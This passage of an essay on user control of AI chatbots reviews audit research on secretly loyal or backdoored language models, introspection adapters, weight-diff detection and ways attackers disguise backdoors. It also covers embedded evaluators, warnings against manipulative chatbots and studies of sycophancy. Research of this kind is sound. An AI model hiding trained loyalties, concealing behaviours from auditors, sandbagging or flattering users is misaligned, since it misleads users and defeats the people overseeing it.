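
The 17% represents 5 successes in 30 attempts, and most other combinations of technique and model did worse. With so few attempts, a technique that works 10% of the time could fail all 30 by chance. But the first three rows cover 1,350 attempts with no successes, which chance is unlikely to explain.

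An automated auditor called Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, did no better at these levels. When Lamerton and Roger told Petri which politician and what kind of user to test, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of such conversations even before it was trained to be loyal. Without an untrained copy for comparison, an auditor could easily have concluded that a model had been trained to be loyal when it had not.

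An auditor who suspects a loyalty could in principle test every possible beneficiary in every possible situation. The number of conversations needed is:

conversations = beneficiaries × situations × conversations for each pair

Testing a model that gives financial advice on 200 funds in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search like this impractical and suggest starting with the most likely beneficiaries. If the model came from a bank, an auditor would sensibly start with the bank's own funds.

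The loyalty was much easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted examples with harmless conversations in three proportions. They drew 100 random examples from each mixture and had another AI model rate how worrying each was, from 1 to 5.

| Planted share of the training data | Examples rated 5 | How many of those were planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
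| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These counts are tiny. A random sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 planted examples, so the check probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. Still, an auditor needs only one good example to learn the politician's name, and the conversation tests had failed because the auditor didn't know it.

The planted examples were also easier to detect because they encouraged extreme acts, which stand out among ordinary chats. Examples that nudged savers towards a fund with slightly higher charges would look like normal financial advice. The experiments on subliminal learning also showed that models can pass on some traits through data that looks harmless to any reader. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might get past their check.

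Talking to a model may not reveal that it is manipulative, and people who download open weights usually don't have the training data that would make manipulation easier to detect. This supports the Free Software Foundation's demand for the data. Publication lets people look for problems but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice them, as the backdoor in the open-source xz compression software showed in 2024.

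### What the weights can reveal without the data

Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, but other researchers have tried to find hidden behaviour from the weights alone. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for testing audit tools. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, forming emotional bonds with them or being secretly loyal to a country, and was trained not to disclose it.

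An AI agent investigated each model with a different set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is generous. With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

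That tool doesn't examine the model's internals, but it requires removing the chat format, which the saver couldn't do in her bank's chat window. She could do it with a downloaded model, so open weights can help even an auditor who never looks at them.

Tools that did examine the internals were less successful. They worked better than ordinary chat on some models, but often made the agent perform worse on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to use a helpful tool, was confused by noisy output, or drew no conclusion from the right evidence. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, so a more capable model might get better results with the same tools.

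The agent reliably identified flattery and emotional bonding through chat alone, because they show up in ordinary replies. This is encouraging, since both are common worries about companion chatbots. Deferring to users who are wrong, a form of sycophancy, was much harder to spot. The agent found it in 17 of 64 investigations using chat alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read transcripts of longer conversations between Petri and the model.

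Some of the failures may not have been the auditor's fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B did.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, took another approach and trained models to report on themselves. Their method has three steps.

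1. The researchers make hundreds of copies of one model and give each a known quirk, such as always choosing the cheapest house.
2. They train a single LoRA adapter that makes each copy describe its own quirk when asked.
3. They attach this adapter to a suspicious model that someone else has fine-tuned from the same original, and ask it the same kind of question.

With this adapter, the agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. Training the adapter takes a lot of work, but the researchers have published theirs, and anyone with the hardware for a 70-billion-parameter model can use it on other models fine-tuned from the same original.

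Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a public reconstruction of the model from the four-team game. Of the 52 habits that served the hidden objective in the original game, the model admitted to 16 with the adapter and 2 without it. It never mentioned the objective itself, so an auditor would have learned about habits such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not why the model had them.

The adapter can also report behaviour that a model doesn't have. In a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, 33.0% of replies from two models that sandbagged described such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of replies from models with other hidden behaviours. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested introspection adapters on seven hidden behaviours and found success rates from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model had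 learned it. An alternative method in the same paper gives steadier results but requires the model's training data.

That alternative also shows why a model still needs testing even when its training data is available. It predicted broad misalignment, like that produced by training on insecure code, even when this wasn't obvious from the training examples.

The most promising recent result for people without the data comes from comparing two sets of weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on a small Qwen model with several planted backdoors. Their comparison begins with a subtraction:

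change = weights after fine-tuning − weights before fine-tuning

Software then finds the main directions in this change and ranks the words that each one makes the model more likely to produce. If someone had secretly trained a model to talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top. In 11 of 12 tests, the best version of the method placed a telltale word among the first ten. It did not need the training data or the phrase that triggered the backdoor.

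The researchers knew which word to look for when they scored the lists, though, and a real auditor wouldn't. Someone checking a model's financial advice might see a fund's name at the top and investigate, or might overlook it among unrelated words. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that an attacker could use one kind of disguise to hide a backdoor from this method, or another kind to hide it from methods that compare the two models' outputs or activations. No single method withstood both. The researchers describe their scores as a way to compare tools, not as a complete detector.

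The subtraction also requires a trustworthy original model. Because the weights of both DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776 are public, the subtraction could show what Perplexity changed when it turned one into the other. But if DeepSeek had planted an aim in R1 before releasing it, both models might well contain that aim, and the subtraction would cancel it out. Introspection adapters have a similar weakness. They revealed a hidden behaviour in 8% to 10% of replies when it was already in the original model, compared with 22% to 26% when someone had added it later.

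These methods therefore partly make up for missing data, mainly for models that a third party has fine-tuned from a public original. Even for those, the test models may make the methods look more effective than they are. *Diff Mining* cites other researchers' argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to catch because the training leaves such clear traces.

### Is the hosted model the one that passed the audit?

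Even a perfect audit only covers the copy of the model that the auditor examined. A user who downloads a model can check that it matches that copy by using a checksum, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters even one number in it. If the auditor publishes the checksum of the examined model, the user can calculate her own and compare the two in a few minutes.

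A customer of a hosted service has no model file to check. The service may run a compressed copy, add a system prompt or switch models, and the chat window will look the same. A service can make such a change without bad intent, as Perplexity did with its compressed R1 1776.

An auditor can use a statistical test to compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models this way and found that 11 gave detectably different answers from the published weights.

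Such a test takes more questions than most users would ask. Suppose the trusted copy recommends the bank's own fund 30% of the time and the bank's version does so 45% of the time. An auditor would need about 160 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison could miss a preference that appeared only after someone mentioned an inheritance. The bank could also try to recognise the auditor's questions and send them to an honest model, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests.

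A stronger approach uses processors that can issue a signed statement of which program and weights they have loaded. A customer's software can check the statement before sending a question. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The statement also has to cover the system prompt, or the bank could keep its sales instruction there. In principle, a host could also supply a cryptographic proof that a reply came from particular weights, but for a large model, producing the proof takes far more computing than generating the reply.

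If the weights are secret, outsiders have no trusted copy to compare the model with, so someone has to inspect the models inside the company and report back.

### Auditors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove confidential details.

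In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

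A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

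METR also acknowledged that this judgment was uncertain. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what the evidence showed overall.

According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. Outsiders can't check that estimate against the evidence Anthropic redacted.

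OpenAI announced its own programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, and Goodfire, which specialises in model internals. Each has an agreed area of work. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or human control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the group's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused Apollo access to something important, readers could at least learn that the audit was incomplete.

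Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before release. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for having them work inside the companies instead. It raises three concerns that a final test in a chat window can't settle: some of the worst problems can occur earlier, while a company is using an unreleased model internally; many risks depend on how the company supervises the model; and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

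Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to bring them in, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

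The most relevant of these projects for people worried about manipulation may be one by Transluce. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. The work should show how far to trust those tests, but six weeks is a short time to examine every way a model might mislead people.

The main attraction of leaving audits to experts is that the saver gains something without doing any work. But the experts' work concerns developers, and most of it concerns catastrophic risks. None of these arrangements covers her bank's chatbot. Even if METR found nothing wrong with a model, the bank could still add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to sell the bank's funds.

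### Warnings during the conversation

Even if nobody has audited her chatbot, the saver might benefit from a warning when it starts to manipulate her. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether such warnings help, using 488 people in the United States who each asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday subject. The chatbot, adapted from Shen and colleagues' study, had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

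About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted them after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible aim.

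Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The chatbot was trying to raise that rating.

| Interface | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 250 | 15.3 points |
| DISARM | 238 | 3.3 points |

The warnings cut the average shift by 12 points, or 78%. After adjusting for the subject of the conversation, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 7.9 to 16.3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. By contrast, the warning and "Sponsored" labels on Salvi and colleagues' book-selling chatbot had no statistically significant effect on what people chose.

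People using DISARM offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They disputed the chatbot's advice or asked for something more specific more often than they confronted it about its intentions, which they did in only 4.6% of messages. Those who went along with the chatbot most also tended to shift most, but this is a correlation, and people who were already sceptical may have argued more.

The study measured beliefs immediately after one conversation. Participants had to send at least seven messages, whereas in real life the best response to a warning might be to end the conversation. Smith and colleagues worry that a protective interface could backfire by reassuring people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot.

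A bigger problem is that DISARM drew its warnings from the chatbot's own plans. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it would use, if any, and which hidden aim the tactic would serve. The researchers did this to test whether accurate warnings would help before anyone had built a system that could produce them. The experiment therefore shows what people do with nearly ideal information, but provides little evidence about whether software could supply that information in practice.

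Smith and colleagues also tried to detect manipulation from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies, and then an AI model labelled the same replies. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa between the two researchers was 0.35 to 0.49, depending on the label. Between the AI model and the researchers, it was only 0.01 to 0.11, which is little better than guessing.

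If the bank told its chatbot to sell expensive funds, it would have no reason to show customers the chatbot's plans, and the same is true of any operator with a hidden aim. A developer might be able to warn customers instead, by monitoring its models' reasoning wherever other businesses use them, but customers would then depend on the developer to warn them about companies that pay it. The saver could run her own warning program, but it would have to rely on the text of the conversation alone, which is the method that failed.

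No participant talked to an honest chatbot, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. It's also unclear how much the warnings made people more discerning and how much they simply made people distrust the chatbot. Participants who saw the warnings rated it less ethical and less reliable, as they should have, but also less capable. A false warning about an honest chatbot might have a similar effect and lead someone to reject good advice about a pension or a medical symptom.

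False alarms could easily outnumber true ones if most chatbots are honest. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 chatbots have a hidden aim, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It would give correct warnings about 9 chatbots and false warnings about 99. People who got eleven false warnings for every true one would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

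## When users choose the influence that harms them

Even a perfect warning system would not alert a saver who tells her own model to back her up, because the only aim in the conversation is hers. If people often use their control this way, the fourth premise of the case for user control, that what users choose serves them, is doubtful. This objection makes two testable claims. The first is that many people will choose flattery, confirmation or companionship when they can. The second is that these weaken their judgment or relationships even when nobody else is trying to manipulate them.

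### What people choose after trying the alternatives

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in the United States. In one, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three chatbots. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and format, but one agreed with the user, one stayed impartial, and one questioned the user's reasoning. Participants knew them only as Models A, B and C. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance.

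Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

The result is less damning than it may sound, because nearly half the participants chose one of the other chatbots after only three exchanges with each. Nobody told them which model was the flattering one, so the study doesn't show that people would pick a setting labelled "agrees with you". In another of the five studies, 228 people rated how much they would want different kinds of support from someone close to them or from an AI. They considered emotional support and validation much more important from a person. People apparently like getting this support from a chatbot even though they say they want it mainly from people close to them.

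### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

AI models often agree with users even when users leave the settings alone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

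Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed for a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares participants' ratings after sycophantic and critical replies.

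| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received critical ones.

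These experiments didn't include a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After a single conversation, the sycophantic chatbot hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, so the studies don't contradict each other. But when a user switches a chatbot from candid to supportive, the loss of criticism may do more harm than the added flattery.

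Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Some participants called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". Flattery is hard to avoid by choice because people who mistake it for an impartial opinion have no reason to turn it off. Making a chatbot sound drier wouldn't help, since the friendly and machine-like replies had about the same effect on how people judged the conflict.

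### What happens after several weeks

The longest of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies followed 1,364 people over three weeks. Some had no chatbot, while the rest discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

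Both effects are small. Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the group averages ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. The value of d was 0.19 for advice-seeking and 0.20 for satisfaction. If satisfaction scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

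The satisfaction result was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had planned to look at it but not as a main test. They detected no difference in how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or their intellectual humility. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that small effects can matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That is true, but a three-week study can't show whether the effects would grow, level off or fade. The researchers also assigned the chatbots at random, so the study doesn't show how flattery affects the people who would have chosen it.

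Companionship showed a clearer sign of harm. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the activations of a Llama model to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

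At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the sessions, and it increased faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", in which people enjoy something less but still want more of it. They found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

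People liked moderately warm models best, and these models also produced the strongest attachment. If a company let users adjust a model's warmth, those who chose the setting they found most pleasant would probably end up near the one most likely to make them attached.

### An accurate chatbot that people like less

When users ask a model for less flattery, the request works reasonably well. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini a system prompt telling it to put accuracy before agreement. They compared the result with the model's ordinary behaviour and with its behaviour under two prompts that asked for more sycophancy.

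On a benchmark with two possible answers to each question, the ordinary model agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The accuracy-first prompt reduced this to 54.8%. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The first column of figures below shows how often each version ended with the right answer. The other two columns come from a study in which 200 people discussed subjects such as a four-day working week with one of the versions.

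| System prompt | Right answers under pressure | Discussions after which the person's opinion changed | Discussions after which the person's confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| None | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Be supportive, with gentle criticism | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Agree and validate | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

The accuracy-first version was no worse on ordinary knowledge questions, but users liked it less. They rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, while the most sycophantic version got 4.47. For satisfaction, it got 3.76 and the ordinary model got 4.41. They also trusted it less than the ordinary model, although it was much better at sticking to a correct answer.

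Opinions changed about equally often with every version, so flattery didn't make the chatbot noticeably more persuasive. With about 50 people per version, though, the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the accuracy-first version than after talking to the ordinary model. Whether that helped depends on whether they had been overconfident, which the study didn't measure.

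Naveed and Fain tested accuracy and popularity on different tasks, so participants didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and the study can't show whether participants disliked its disagreement or its tone. If the problem was tone, developers could fix it without bringing back the flattery.

The more sycophantic prompts earned no better ratings than the ordinary model. Most users may therefore have little reason to ask for more flattery, since the default already gives them as much as they enjoy. It is harder to get people to turn the flattery down and keep it down.

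### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people seek out harmful agreement in daily life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such agreement in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each relevant conversation for "disempowerment potential", meaning its potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. For example, a conversation scored highly if Claude confirmed a delusion, or if the user repeatedly let Claude decide what to say to a partner.

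Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

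Users often sought this influence themselves. In conversations that could distort their beliefs, they typically asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, then built on its agreement and rarely tested whether the suspicion was true. Many also asked for exact messages to send to romantic partners or relatives. Some later told Claude they regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They fell well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because those users often noticed and regretted it. A company that trains its model on such ratings would therefore learn about some of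 the harm but be misled about the rest.

These figures come from one company's own product, the researchers saw only single conversations, and people who rate a conversation may not be typical users. "Potential" means only that harm could have occurred. Signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, although many people who are harmed would never mention it to the chatbot.

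### Feeling in control can make people less careful

Control may also change how people behave. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2012) describes a "control paradox" in privacy, in which people who feel more in control of their personal information reveal more of it, sometimes at greater risk. The paper compares this to evidence that drivers who wear seat belts tend to drive more recklessly.

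In their first experiment, 132 students answered questions for profiles on a new campus website. The researchers told some students that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. Random publication gave students less control but also halved the chance that anyone would see their answers. Even so, students in that group answered only 61.5% of the most intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% among those who expected every profile to be published.

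In a later experiment, researchers asked 134 people about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. Some knew only that the researchers would publish their answers. Others could tick a box to permit publication, and they let the researchers publish more sensitive answers. Everyone who had a single box for all the answers ticked it. In one group, everyone also agreed to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which made them much easier to identify.

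The first experiment has another possible explanation, because the students with less control were also less certain about what would happen. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) uses uncertainty about risk to explain a related puzzle, the gap between people's stated concern for privacy and what they disclose. The tick-box experiment is harder to explain this way. Brandimarte and colleagues claim only that people responded more to the feeling of control than to the risk, not that anyone revealed too much.

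None of these participants used a chatbot, so applying the results to AI is a guess. But a saver who has written her own instructions might well check the model's answers less often, or tell it more about her finances. Her instructions would let her control the model's tone, but they wouldn't make it more reliable about funds.

### Is chosen flattery manipulation?

If the saver asks for flattery and gets it, nobody has covertly steered her, so it isn't manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account. The case is different if a developer trained the model to flatter because flattered customers come back, since the developer has an aim she may not know about.

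A definition based on how the influence works gives a less clear-cut answer. Suppose she asks for encouragement before a job interview, knows that the model would encourage anyone, and feels braver. The encouragement hasn't exploited her reasoning. But suppose she tells the model to back her up, asks about a risky fund a month later, and takes its approval as evidence that the fund is good. The model has given her no reason to believe this, and her own instruction has misled her. This is close enough to manipulation to cause the same harm, even though she set it up. The people who called sycophantic models "objective" made the same kind of mistake.

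Whether she acts autonomously when she chooses flattery is a separate question. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, such as a chatbot's approval, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. When people want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, they have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Course notes from Pomona College quote his view that people exercise free will in "securing the conformity" of their will to such volitions.

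Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts, and the saver could resemble any of them.

- **The unwilling addict** takes the drug but wishes that a different desire would win. The saver turns flattery on whenever she feels low and wishes she wouldn't.
- **The willing addict** is glad to be moved by the desire for the drug. The saver enjoys agreement, has thought about it, and is happy to enjoy it.
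- **The wanton** has no view about which desire should win. The saver has never considered whether she ought to want so much agreement.

Only the unwilling saver acts against her own considered wishes, so the complaint that flattery undermines autonomy is strongest in her case. Frankfurt held that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't stop. The saver who approves of her taste for flattery seems to be in the same position. But she might have come to approve of it through months of being agreed with, and comparing her desire for flattery with her approval of that desire wouldn't reveal this.

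The experiments don't show how common each case is, because the researchers didn't ask people whether they approved of their own preferences. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages sound like unwilling addicts. Kirk and colleagues found that people wanted more of something they liked less, which also suggests unwilling addiction, but a person can enjoy something less and still approve of wanting it.

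### The case for letting people choose

Adults choose sympathetic friends and newspapers that share their politics, and few people think anyone should stop them. An opponent of paternalism can argue that people should be equally free to choose how their chatbots treat them. The average harms measured so far are small, and a company that overrides its customers' choices for their own good gains the power that user control was supposed to take away.

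Some researchers who worry about flattery accept part of this argument. Sharma and colleagues write that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. They also warn that an AI system risks disempowering people if it replaces their values with its own, even with good intentions.

Flattery may also help some people. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed posts and comments by about 54,000 users of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People who were isolated, or were dealing with trauma or mental illness, often sought affirmation for emotional support. Noshin and colleagues conclude that trying to remove sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. However, these are self-reports, and feeling better after a conversation doesn't show that it helped in the long run. Other users on the same forum compared their need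 for ChatGPT's approval to an addiction.

The anti-paternalist argument has two weak points. It assumes that people know what they are choosing, but many users don't recognise flattery. Better labels could partly solve this without taking any option away. It also treats the user as the only person affected. If a chatbot persuades someone that he was right to insult his sister, she may never get an apology, even though she had no say in his settings.

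It is therefore a good argument against banning supportive chatbots but a poor one for keeping today's defaults, because most users never asked for a model that agrees with them 70% of the time. A developer could make candour the default and offer a clearly labelled supportive mode. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that style options alone will be enough and would prefer developers to reduce sycophancy in the models themselves.

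### Locking a candid setting in advance

The unwilling saver can also bind herself while she is thinking clearly. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A chatbot could let its users bind themselves in a similar way.

1. The saver writes a rule, such as "Give the strongest objection to any investment before saying anything in its favour."
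2. She decides what it covers. She might want candour about money but not about a bereavement.
3. She chooses a delay, perhaps three days, before any request to weaken the rule takes effect.
4. The software applies the rule even if she asks it to stop during a conversation.

An ordinary custom instruction lacks the last two steps, because she can delete it or persuade the model to ignore it at any time. The delay enforces her own decision, unlike a company restriction, and is meant to last longer than the mood in which she wants flattery.

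A lock would do little for the other two savers. The one who is happy with her taste for flattery has no reason to set it, and the one who has never thought about the matter probably won't look for it. The software could ask every new user how much candour they want, which would at least make them think about it once.

Self-binding also conflicts with full control. If the saver runs the model on her own computer and knows how to change its settings, she can remove any lock she has installed. A company could enforce the lock better, but she would then depend on that company, which may earn more if she comes back for the flattery. A friend could hold the password instead. But the saver can still open a different chatbot, no matter who enforces the lock.

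There is limited evidence that people use even the simpler, unlocked kind of setting. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who wrote prompts to curb flattery, for instance by giving ChatGPT a more critical persona. This shows that some people want less flattery, but not how many write such prompts or how long they keep them. Members of a forum about ChatGPT are also probably keener than most users to adjust it. In Neumann and colleagues' survey, few people wanted to edit a system prompt without restriction, so a ready-made candour setting would probably attract more users than a blank prompt box.

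None of the experiments above tested a lock, but one of Kirk and colleagues' results gives some reason to try a temporary one. People who talked to the cold versions of the model gradually found them more engaging, by about 4 points out of 100 over 20 sessions. If users got used to candour in the same way, a lock of a few weeks might outlast the period when they dislike it most. The trial varied the model's warmth, not how readily it disagreed, so this would need its own test.

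## What free software did for people who never read the code

Most people will never retrain a model or write a prompt to curb its flattery. Free software already had this problem, because few computer users can program. Its supporters answered that users can control a program together, even if most never look at the code.

### Individual and collective control

Stallman argues that either the users control a program, or the program controls the users and its developer controls the program. In the second case the developer has power over the users, which Stallman considers unjust even if the developer never abuses it. He also expects abuse, because developers have an incentive to make software "addictive, controlling and manipulative" and generally act in their own interest.

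Stallman's own conversion began with a new Xerox printer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As Self tells it, the printer kept jamming, and Stallman wanted to make it alert everyone on the network when it did. Xerox kept the source code secret, and a programmer elsewhere who had a copy had signed an agreement not to share it. If Stallman had got the code, his colleagues would have wasted less time waiting for printouts, and they wouldn't have had to program anything.

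Stallman's two possibilities leave out the common case of someone who installs a free program and never changes it. That person gets whatever the developer chose, just as a Microsoft customer does. Stallman answers by distinguishing individual control, which only programmers can really exercise, from collective control, which comes from the freedom to share copies and modified versions. *Ubuntu Spyware*, his December 2012 GNU Project essay, explains how collective control is supposed to work.

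1. A user who can program discovers that a free program does something malicious.
2. She publishes a corrected version, called a fork.
3. Other users switch to the fork and abandon the original.
4. Developers who expect this to happen mostly don't add malicious features in the first place.

According to the essay, "most users don't have to move a muscle". The fourth step would protect the most people, but it is the hardest to observe, since nobody hears about a feature that a developer decided not to add. In most of the well-known disputes, the developer went ahead anyway, so these disputes may make collective control look weaker than it is.

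### Ubuntu's shopping results

The company Canonical makes Ubuntu, a version of the free operating system Linux. In October 2012, Ubuntu began showing Amazon products to people searching for files on their own computers.

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, when a user ran a search, the computer sent the search term and the user's internet address to Canonical, then loaded product pictures from Amazon without encryption. Someone on the same wireless network could guess from the pictures what the user was looking for, such as a CV or a document about divorce.

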